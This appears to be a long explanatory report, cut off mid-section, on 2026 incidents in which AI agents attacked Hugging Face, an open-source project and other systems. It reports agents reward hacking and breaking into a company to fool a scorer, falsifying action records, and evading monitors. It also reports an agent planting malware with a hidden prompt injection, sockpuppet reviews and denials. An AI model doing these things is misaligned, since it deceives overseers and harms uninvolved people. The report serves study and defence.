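Hugging Face recovered 17,613 of the attackers' actions, according to the replay of the attack it published as *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. Most came after the agents got in, but the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show 4,914 (28%) on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had reached the production network. Another 7,677 came on 11 July, the day they broke in. The recorded campaign lasted four and a half days, and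 the agents spent about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face.

The total is a minimum because it covers only what Hugging Face could recover. Swarm traces reports more than 80,000 scripts and other payloads, decoded from chains of web links that the agents had created. Hugging Face said these were duplicates of payloads it already knew about, so they don't mean the attack was several times larger than the company thought.

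Many agents took part in the attack, but early reports gave the impression of a single attacker. Hugging Face's first disclosure described one "autonomous AI agent system" working through a swarm of temporary machines, and Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) referred to a single agent in its headline. The company's later timeline still refers to "the agent" throughout. Hugging Face could easily mistake the agents for one because many of them worked through the same hijacked container and shared the same stolen credentials.

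METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best count of the agents involved. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, a similar organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The attackers were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched on the benchmark, which numbered at least in the tens of thousands. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly.

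Evidence from outside OpenAI is consistent with many agents having taken part. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a reprint of a security company's report, catalogues 544 items that the agents left in two public Hugging Face repositories during eight and a half hours of the attack. The items include four separate systems for controlling hijacked machines and dozens of differently named families of tools. One agent could have written all of them, but they look more like the work of many agents solving the same problems in parallel.

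The number of agents also explains some of the speed, because an agent that found a credential or a flaw could post it and others could immediately build on it without repeating the work. METR found that hundreds of agents dropped what they were doing and joined the attack after one showed that a malicious dataset could read a worker's files. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the most important coordinators. METR does not know why. The agents that joined the VPN and copied the source code were therefore part of a much smaller group, and Hugging Face did not shut them out until 13 July.

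### The two models

METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal OpenAI research model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The research model is similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Only a small number of staff used it, and OpenAI never meant to release it.

The research model carried out the main attack, from the malicious datasets to the VPN and the source code. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller but not trivial part. One of its agents used the template injection to run code on a Hugging Face worker, but the cluster blocked it from going further. Others used stolen credentials to read a few rows from private datasets.

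This is limited evidence of what a publicly sold model can do when its safeguards are off. The GPT-5.6 agents had access to the message board, where other agents had already posted credentials and methods. The agent that ran code on a worker was reproducing another agent's earlier attack, which is easier than discovering a new one. The small share of GPT-5.6 agents also doesn't show that the model was incapable of more, since neither company reports a run in which it had to work alone.

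### Why the agents wanted to get in

Hugging Face saw that the agents kept looking for ExploitGym and CyberGym files, and reasonably inferred that they were trying to cheat on their test by stealing the solutions. OpenAI gives much the same explanation in its report, describing the attack as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to get a good score without doing the task as intended.

METR agrees that the agents were trying to cheat but found that most of them weren't after the answers. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent must submit a "flag", a piece of data that it should be able to get only by breaking into the target program. Within hours of finding one another on the message board, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task.

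The agents expected to be caught if they simply submitted them. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Much of the activity on the board therefore went into trying to fool this scorer. The agents tried to build easier copies of the target programs and to falsify the records of what they had done. Hugging Face was attractive because it might hold records of other models' attempts at the same kind of test, which could have shown how the scoring worked. METR and Redwood Research told Forlini (2026) that "the main reason they attacked Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked" (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

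The agents broke into Hugging Face to get around such a check, but as METR understands it, OpenAI had not switched one on. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and passed.

METR's explanation is more convincing than Hugging Face's because it is based on the agents' written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, and the stolen files fit either motive. Past attempts at a benchmark could contain solutions and could also show how a scorer grades them. The search of Hugging Face's Slack for information about the evaluation also makes more sense if the agents wanted to know how OpenAI would judge them. Some of the 700 agents may still have been looking for solutions.

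There are also two reasons for caution about METR's account. The transcripts were so long that its researchers had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and METR warns that these often sided with the agent they were reading about. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. Neither problem casts much doubt on the central point about the scorer, which appears repeatedly in the agents' own words.

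Many of the agents' tasks may have been impossible, which gave them a particular reason to cheat. ExploitGym gives the agent a specific flaw to exploit, but some of these flaws can't be used to get the flag. The benchmark's creators think this is true of roughly 30 to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An agent that had correctly decided its task was impossible had no honest way to solve it but could still try to trick the scorer.

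METR found that agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the results to help them cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help the other agents on the board.

### Unusual conditions and ordinary weaknesses

The test differed from normal use of an AI product in several ways. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It gave some agents far more room to reason than customers get, and agents with more room were more likely to end up on the message board. Most of the attackers ran a model that OpenAI had trained to keep going.

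OpenAI says its usual product safeguards would have made a large difference. In preliminary experiments after the attack, giving models the instructions and surrounding software of its coding product, Codex, could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI also says a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous steps. OpenAI ran the experiments itself and has an obvious interest in this conclusion. The experiments are also of little use for judging deliberate attacks, because criminals can run openly available models without these safeguards. OpenAI expects attackers to start using groups of agents like this one.

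The weaknesses at Hugging Face, by contrast, were familiar. Users had left tokens in public, a service that handled strangers' files could be tricked into running them as code, and software on one worker could reach credentials for much of the company. Akamai, which sells security services, divides the attack into seven steps in *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* and argues that none would have looked unusual in a professional security test in 2015. Marius Horatau (2026) similarly argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that OpenAI failed at basic security by putting agents trained to hack in an environment that was not built to hold hostile code.

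The programmer Simon Willison (2026) read Hugging Face's timeline and called the attack "very sophisticated". This is compatible with Akamai's view. Template injection is an old kind of flaw, but the agents had to discover that Hugging Face's workers had one, then connect it to a service account, an access tool and a VPN key that had no obvious relation to it. Human attackers do this too, but they usually take longer and rarely have hundreds of people trying alternatives at the same time.

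The weaknesses were familiar, so known precautions could have limited the damage. Even with code running on 41 workers, the agents could not reach the private source code until they bypassed the network restrictions protecting it. They did this with a VPN key that Hugging Face had stored in a cluster they could already read.

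## What firewalls and monitoring did during the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face and OpenAI both had firewalls, access limits and monitoring tools when the agents attacked, and many of these worked. Most of the 17,600 recorded actions failed, according to Fortune's (2026) report on Hugging Face's timeline, and tools at both companies raised alerts. But the agents usually looked for another route when a barrier stopped them, and staff at both companies responded to the alerts too late or did too little.

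### Barriers that held and barriers that gave way

OpenAI ran its hacking test in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct connection to the internet. On 9 July an agent took control of the machine running its sandbox and tried to go online from there, but OpenAI reports that its outbound controls blocked the connection. The agent then turned to Artifactory, a program the sandboxes used to install software. Artifactory had internet access to download software packages, and the agent exploited flaws in it to send other requests too. This made Artifactory a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own access on someone else's behalf, like the Hugging Face worker that later read its own files for an outsider.

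OpenAI had rebuilt Artifactory days earlier, after agents took it over in June. On 6 July, three attempts to fetch outside web pages through the rebuilt version failed. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent found a way that worked.

Hugging Face's perimeter kept out direct connections. The agents' base, a container on Modal, had no direct network path to the company's clusters, according to the timeline's summary quoted by Schneier. The agents had to go through the preview workers, which routinely open strangers' files. According to noze's summary of the timeline, the software checked a list of approved web addresses before fetching anything those files referred to. The list covered only remote addresses, so the check did not apply to the agents' dataset, which pointed to files on the worker's own disk.

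Filters on outgoing traffic often block addresses with a bad reputation. Such a filter would have been little use here because the agents never set up a server of their own. They passed commands and stolen data through public datasets, text-sharing sites and services that record web requests. As noze points out, these all have excellent reputations.

Inside the network, the clusters' permissions stopped one GPT-5.6 Sol agent from listing the rest of its cluster or opening stored secrets, but they did not stop the agent that found the credential for the cluster access tool. According to noze, someone had mistakenly put that tool's account in a group with full administrator rights, probably years earlier. The permission system checked each request against the rights of the account making it, so it allowed the agent to act as an administrator.

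The network restrictions on Hugging Face's source code held for longer. The agents found a key to the code repositories at 19:32 UTC on 11 July but did not download any code until 00:50 on 13 July, after joining the VPN. The restrictions don't explain all of that delay, since the agents found the VPN key only 46 minutes after the repository key. noze reports that the VPN key was for automated systems and that the container could reach 181 devices once it joined. By then, a rule that allowed access from machines on the VPN gave no protection against the agents.

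These refusals did not stop the intrusion because the agents could keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker making 300 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a hundred tries at the same closed port will all fail for the same reason. But the agents varied their methods and returned to earlier leads, which made them more likely to find a gap.

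### Warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the July attack. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. An outside researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found earlier activity. He told Reuters that OpenAI agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, which carries the Reuters report, says there is no evidence that they broke in then. Wiedermann-Moeller argues that catching this activity could have prevented the July attack. That seems plausible, since the July break-in also began with a specially made file, but anyone investigating in May would have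 had to recognise a few odd uploads as an attack.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a machine contacts many ports to find services that answer. Agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the previous evening. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but the alert may have looked less serious because hacking was expected in a hacking test.

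The next alert came on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use of Artifactory crashed it. This time the responders found an unauthorised user, plug-ins that could run commands and other signs that agents had taken over the program. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw, and OpenAI reported it to Artifactory's developer, JFrog. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. They repaired the program but did not address the agents' use of it to communicate and get online, and the agents resumed both on 8 July.

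OpenAI's account mentions no further alert until 19 July, so the whole attack on Hugging Face took place between two alerts. At 12:03 UTC that day, the monitoring tool flagged unusual requests to OpenAI's identity systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and took full control of a machine in OpenAI's own cluster.

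Even then OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI had contacted it the next day as a worried customer, asking whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account the agents had used, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its response. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail of the affair. Hugging Face had by then called the FBI, according to a source quoted in Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, another Reuters report. An OpenAI spokeswoman said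 the report contained inaccuracies but did not identify them.

OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but they did not run on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of the monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is believable because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token". But OpenAI made this estimate after the attack, when it knew what to look for. A page also helps only if the person who receives it stops the run, and on 27 June the on-call staff had a correct warning but let the test continue.

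### A weekend at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's tools detected the attack while it was happening. noze reports that several of them produced signals, including software that watches running programs and a central system that collects security logs, but that nobody connected these signals at the time. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* says the detection system did connect them but failed to raise the alert's priority or call the on-call team. This account fits better with Hugging Face's own disclosure, which says that linking the signals exposed the compromise. If trackr.live is right, nobody was alerted soon enough.

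Hugging Face's disclosure does not give the time of the first monitoring signal. The agents first read a worker's secrets at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July and ran their first command on a worker at 16:07. Their last recorded action was at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team cut their network access. That was about 46 hours after the first command and nearly 58 hours after they first read the secrets. Hugging Face has since promised that a serious alert will page someone within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that weekend cover was part of the problem.

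Two days is fast compared with the two-week median in Mandiant's cases, but these agents did much of the damage within hours. They posted the first worker's credentials to their message board 26 minutes after stealing them, and they had the VPN key about four hours after their first command. Cutting them off within an hour of the first command would probably have protected the VPN key and the cluster credentials. A team that took a day would have lost both but could still have saved the source code, which the agents began downloading after almost 33 hours.

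The agents also became harder to remove the longer they stayed. Early on Saturday, the security team might have removed them by shutting down the workers and replacing a few credentials. By Sunday evening, the agents held credentials for many other systems, and a lot of those credentials would still work after the team rebuilt every hijacked machine.

### Why real alerts get lost

Security teams ignore alerts partly because most alerts are false, even when the detector is very good. Suppose a company's systems record a million events a day, such as logins, file reads and network connections, and an intruder causes 36 of them. A detector that flags all 36 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless events still raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, so only about 3.5% of its alerts are real (36 of about 1,036). If each alert takes five minutes to check, the team has 86 hours of work every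 day, enough for eleven people on eight-hour shifts.

The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson applied this argument, an example of the base-rate fallacy, to intrusion detection in 1999. People commit the fallacy when they judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare the thing it tests for is. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits a detector much more than its ability to recognise attacks. If the detector in the example caught only half of the malicious events, about 1.8% of its alerts would be real, and doubling its catch rate would raise that share by less than two percentage points. Cutting the original detector's false-alarm rate to a tenth would raise the share to 26%. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless event in 28,000.

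Combining signals can reduce false alarms. If two detectors each wrongly flag 0.1% of a million harmless events a day, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will flag the same event only about once a day. In practice their mistakes tend to be related, since a botched software update can look suspicious to both. A company that waits for both to agree will also miss attacks that only one catches. Still, when a worker opens a strange dataset, then requests a cluster credential, then contacts a new machine, that sequence deserves more attention than three unconnected alerts.

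Hugging Face's case differs from the example because the agents took so many actions, with several thousand recorded on 11 July alone. If all of these had appeared in Hugging Face's logs as malicious events, most of the alerts in the example would have been real. However, many of the actions took place on the hijacked container or on other companies' websites, and others looked routine, such as a worker fetching a public dataset. The base-rate problem helps explain why a company might give individual alerts a low priority, but it is a weaker excuse once the software has connected them.

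A similar problem appears after a company knows it is under attack. Most of what the agents tried failed, so the defenders had to find the few actions that mattered among thousands that didn't. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's conclusion that the successful path was "hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones". Reducing false alarms doesn't help, because the failed attempts were also part of the attack.

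### How Hugging Face used language models

Hugging Face used language models first to sort alerts and later to work out what the agents had done. The sorting model reads the output of the company's security tools and is meant to separate real signals from noise. Hugging Face credits this system with revealing the attack. A model can use context that a fixed rule would miss, but it can also raise false alarms, and Hugging Face's disclosure gives no figures for how often that happens. The delayed response also shows that better sorting is of limited use when the result doesn't reach a person.

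The second job, working out what the agents had done, was much larger. While forcing them out, Hugging Face recovered some of their command logs from the hijacked container on Modal. Investigators matched these with logs from the company's own workers and clusters to see which commands had succeeded and what they had accessed or changed.

Much of the material was unreadable at first because the agents had compressed it, split it into pieces and scrambled it with a key. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The investigators found the rest by reproducing the agents' key and unscrambling the data. The work was urgent because a company that misses a stolen credential may leave it active for the attacker to use again.

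Hugging Face then used language-model agents to analyze the whole record. They grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters of related activity, rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

### When hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face had first tried to do this analysis with leading commercial models, which run on their providers' computers. noze identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face had to send the models large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. The model comes from the Chinese lab Z.ai, according to The Stack. Hugging Face ran it on its own machines, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen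 credentials inside the company.

The refusals put the defenders at a disadvantage. Before it knew whose model had attacked it, Hugging Face observed that usage policies bound its own investigators but not the attacker. That turned out to be more or less true, since OpenAI had deliberately run the agents without its usual filters. The refusals affected the later analysis, where lost time could have left stolen credentials in use for longer. Hugging Face does not say that they delayed cutting off the agents.

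Providers still have good reason to refuse such requests. An investigator and an attacker may both ask a model to explain the same malicious program, and the provider usually can't tell them apart. The GTG-1002 operators got Claude to carry out attacks by deceiving it about the purpose of the work, so a filter that let through anyone claiming to be a defender would be easy to fool. OpenAI says its customer filters would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, which is some evidence that such filters can stop real attacks. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

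Providers can reduce the conflict by checking who defenders are before giving them access to less restricted models. OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to such a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, after the attack. A company has to join before an emergency for this to help, and it may still not want to send its stolen passwords to another company's computers. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams to test their chosen model on real malicious material before they need it and to keep one they can run themselves. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to switch models at short notice because its business is hosting them, but most companies would have to prepare.

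### What the repairs would have changed

Both companies made repairs after the attack. Some would have blocked the agents' way in, and others would have limited how far the agents spread or how long they stayed. Neither company groups the repairs this way, but most are fairly easy to place based on the course of the attack.

| Repair | Company | Likely effect on the July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Closed the flaws in dataset processing | Hugging Face | Blocked the entry route the agents used |
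| Removed Artifactory from the test environment and added separate layers of network isolation | OpenAI | Kept the agents offline, so they could not reach Hugging Face |
| Cut workers off from the cloud service that issues machine credentials | Hugging Face | Limited the spread |
| Tightened the rules on which programs may start in a cluster | Hugging Face | Limited the spread |
| Set serious alerts to page a responder within minutes on any day | Hugging Face | Shortened the stay |
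| Extended the monitoring of models' reasoning to tests like this one, with urgent pages to staff | OpenAI | Stopped the run before entry, or shortened the stay |
| Began building a tool to halt any type of test across the company | OpenAI | Shortened the stay once staff decided to act |

Hugging Face also replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the hijacked machines. This stops anyone from getting back in with what the agents took, but it would not have kept the agents out in July.

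The repairs that block entry have the most obvious benefit, but it is narrow. OpenAI's isolation protects other companies only from OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's fix closes only the flaws the company knows about, so an attacker who finds a new one could again run code on a worker. Hugging Face would then depend on a quick response and on its limits on how far an intruder can spread. The agents took about four hours to get from their first command to the VPN key, so a team that answered a page within minutes would have had a real chance of stopping them before they got the key.

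OpenAI has also changed how it responds to alerts. It aims to have its monitoring system notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody responds. If the new rule had applied on 27 June and OpenAI had rated the port sweep alert as severe, the on-call staff would have needed to show that it was a false alarm before letting the test continue.

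## UK test agents that targeted an open-source project and its maintainers, July 2026

Less than two weeks after Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents, an agent in a British government test tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source program. A student and the program's maintainer stopped it. If they had missed the code, it could have reached everyone who installed the program without the agent having to get through anyone's firewall.

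### Entry through a supplier

Anyone may read the code of an open-source program and suggest changes to it. Projects usually keep their code in a repository, a shared store with a history of every change, on a site such as GitHub. A stranger who has fixed a bug submits a "pull request", a proposal to add the new code. A maintainer, one of the people who run the project, reads the request and either merges the code into the official version or rejects it. Merged code goes into the next release, which users download themselves or get through automatic updates.

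Suppose the accounts staff in the earlier example use an open-source program to read invoices, and an attacker has persuaded its maintainer to merge malicious code. When a clerk's computer checks for updates and downloads the new version, the outbound rule allows it because the connection starts inside the company and goes to an ordinary website. The malicious code can then query the payments database, as the clerk's computer is allowed to, and contact the attacker over the web for instructions. The attacker now has an insider's position without having sent the company anything, and gains a similar position in every other organisation that installs the update.

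This is a supply-chain attack. Firewall rules can't distinguish a good release from a bad one when both come from the same site, so the company depends heavily on the maintainer to notice malicious code. Attackers therefore have good reason to deceive the maintainer. Manipulating people in this way is usually called social engineering, which also covers the phone calls to IT help desks in Mandiant's cases.

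### What the institute was testing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the abilities and risks of advanced AI models, ran the test. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing a new simulated company network with an older one. It tested seven models on the two networks in a total of 122 runs. The agents had to complete a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data.

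AISI gave the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It also switched off the model developers' filters for blocking dangerous hacking requests. The agents ran in sandboxes, and none tried to break out. They could reach strangers' systems through their internet access, whereas the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had to escape their sandbox first.

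AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Agents running Mythos 5, which Anthropic sells only to selected customers for cybersecurity work, took 17 of them, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent in that run opened accounts with six companies that manage domain-name records or make private machines reachable from the internet, and put a malicious server online. It aimed the server at a machine in the simulated network, so it misused real companies' services but did not try to break into the companies.

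### A mistaken target

The most serious run involved a Mythos 5 agent that had failed to solve the challenge as intended. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the agent noticed a machine in the simulated network regularly contacting GitHub, and searched the site for anything connected with the exercise. One repository's name matched a keyword from the exercise. That led the agent to a second developer, whose email address used a domain that machines in the simulated network had looked up. Neither developer was connected to AISI.

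The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes the agent's plan to add malicious code to one developer's software, wait for an automatic update to install it on a machine in the simulated network, and then take over that machine. The plan could not have worked, because the machine did not depend on that software. But merging the code would still have compromised anyone working on the project and, through its release system, anyone who later downloaded the program.

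The agent combined its malicious code with a working bug fix and submitted both as a pull request. It had studied the project's history to estimate when the maintainer would be online. It also left a prompt injection, text meant to make another AI system do what the attacker wants, in a bug report on GitHub. The text was hidden from human readers and aimed at the AI coding assistants that developers use to handle such reports. The agent also contacted the developers directly under invented identities. It sent them five file transfers, two with malicious code and three with messages urging them to accept the change.

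### The student and the maintainer

Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, read the pull request and publicly warned the maintainer that it contained malware. The agent denied this and rewrote the pull request's history to remove the evidence. It later said that it had accidentally left in some code from private testing. It tried three versions of the malicious code, replacing each after someone exposed it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* identifies the project as myNetwork and gives Demir's account.

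The agent also created a second GitHub account and used it to pose as a user of the program who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. It planned the timing of this post so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated", according to a summary of the agent's reasoning that Willison reproduces. The agent then used the first account to thank the second for checking.

The pressure nearly worked on Demir, who did not know he was arguing with an AI agent and began to doubt his own conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, evaluated it with Claude's help, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, although the agent briefly gained access to an isolated environment where someone was testing its code.

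Human review worked here, but AISI thinks the margin was narrow in several of the cases because no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. Demir was a bystander, and a smaller or quieter project might have had nobody like him. As well as reading and arguing, he ran the code, and the agent's fake accounts could not persuade him to disregard the results.

### An alarm about Tor

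On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the pull request. Within an hour of the alert, they stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. Later that day, AISI disabled access to the tested models for all its users and briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

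The response was fast, but the alarm was raised late. The unsanctioned activity started on 25 July, and the main run lasted about 34 hours. Infobae reports that this run ended because it ran out of time, after the maintainer had refused again. If so, the attack on the project was already over when AISI stopped the remaining runs.

Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* points out that Tor traffic looked suspicious because the agents already had legitimate internet access. A connection to GitHub would not have looked suspicious, since AISI allowed it. The agent's use of Tor raised the alarm, so the same attack over ordinary connections might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It is now adding some, along with tighter controls on what its agents can reach.

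### How often Mythos 5 did this

The Hacker News warned that comparing 17 actions with two gave "a count, not a rate", but AISI's totals allow a rough rate. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

Counting runs is better than dividing 17 actions by 43 runs, because the actions were unevenly spread. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) attributes seven of them to the run with the pull request. The nine runs also differed in severity. In four, agents exposed attack tools on their own machines to the internet, which is much less serious than tricking a stranger into installing malware.

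The 43 runs weren't fully independent. One Mythos 5 agent published its GitHub login details so that other agents on the same challenge could use them, and later agents found and used what it had left. Some of the nine runs may therefore have gone wrong partly because an earlier one did. Even if all 43 had been independent, the 95% margin of error would put the underlying rate between about 11% and 35%.

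The 21% comes from agents that had a hacking task, open internet access, no filters and, in some runs, faulty instructions. Few customers would combine these conditions, so the figure does not predict how agents behave in ordinary use. Anthropic says the protections on its commercial systems would have flagged the behaviour, according to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026). AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

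### Why the agent went after real people

Willison calls it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets when they had internet access and no filters. That set-up made the attacks possible, but it doesn't explain why five other models in the same test didn't attack any, unless they were less capable.

Faulty instructions may have contributed. In some runs, AISI accidentally gave agents a prompt that led them to believe they couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. The OpenAI agents with impossible ExploitGym tasks were in a similar situation. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

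AISI also had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, because it assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need this. Later experiments suggest that a clear prohibition would have helped a lot. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI recreated the incident with simulated tools and no internet access. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full record with a summary, and the researchers edited the summary that Mythos 5 had when it was about to submit the malicious code. When they added 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real, the model continued the attack in all 25 replays. It continued in only 3 of 25 when they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK".

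So the prohibition worked far better than the facts about who would be harmed, though 3 in 25 is still a high failure rate for an explicit order. An order from the user at the start of the task might have worked better than one in a summary.

Anthropic's replays of the incident suggest that the timing of a warning also matters. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% when researchers had edited its notes beforehand to point out the possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model gave it up in 2% of replays, and explicit evidence that the developers were real raised this only to 5%. Infobae reports that Anthropic calls this "momentum". The agent's notes on its progress made its plan seem already checked, so it didn't reconsider. This would also explain why AISI's 16 clarifications had no effect, since they arrived after the agent had chosen its target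 and prepared the code.

It is less clear whether the agent thought the people were real. During the original run it wrote that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it apparently concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. Its summaries described them with words such as "persona", so each time the agent shortened its record, it could carry a wrong guess forward as an established fact.

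An honest mistake doesn't explain all the evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real and found 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the answers of the models they tested, all concluding that he was simulated. In one, the model reasoned that a proper exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. That argument assumes that the exercise required the attack. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it finish its task. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they don't know the details of the training.

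Some news reports went further and said the model knew it was causing harm. In the replays, Mythos 5 often said that continuing would harm a real person, and it often continued. But the researchers generally questioned the model in one copy of a situation and let it keep working in another. In many of the attacks, the models' written reasoning did not mention harm to real people. Mythos 5 could evidently recognise the harm when asked, but it often failed to consider it while working.

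### Later tests of other models

AISI then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether other models would attack uninvolved outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the four other models in 1% or less. Mythos 5's rate was much higher than in the July test, partly because these runs began with a record of failed attempts, which put the agent in a position similar to that of the agent that had attacked myNetwork.

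Two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, scored 0.3% and 0%, but this may not mean they are safer, because they suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that the challenge was a test of their behaviour. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain because in 89% of its runs it stated that its command results were fabricated. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to open a GitHub account, so it might attack more often where those obstacles are lower.

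All these explanations still come from AISI, which ran the original test, and Anthropic, which made the model. In October 2026, AISI was sharing the transcripts for independent review with METR, which had also investigated the Hugging Face attack.

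## Three breaches of exposed systems: Medicare, a Spanish company and a Meta test

The agent in the UK test needed a maintainer to accept its malicious code before it could reach anyone else's machine. In three other cases that became public in August and September 2026, agents attacked systems that were already open to the internet. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government statistics portal, an unidentified attacker used an agent against a company in Spain, and a Meta model exploited a flaw in an outside service during a test. There is little evidence that any of the agents breached a whole network, although some reports described the cases that way.

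### One application or the network behind it

An attacker breaches an application by making one program do something its owner does not allow, such as showing a customer someone else's orders. In a network compromise, the attacker goes on to reach other machines or accounts in the same organisation. This is called lateral movement, and it usually requires more credentials.

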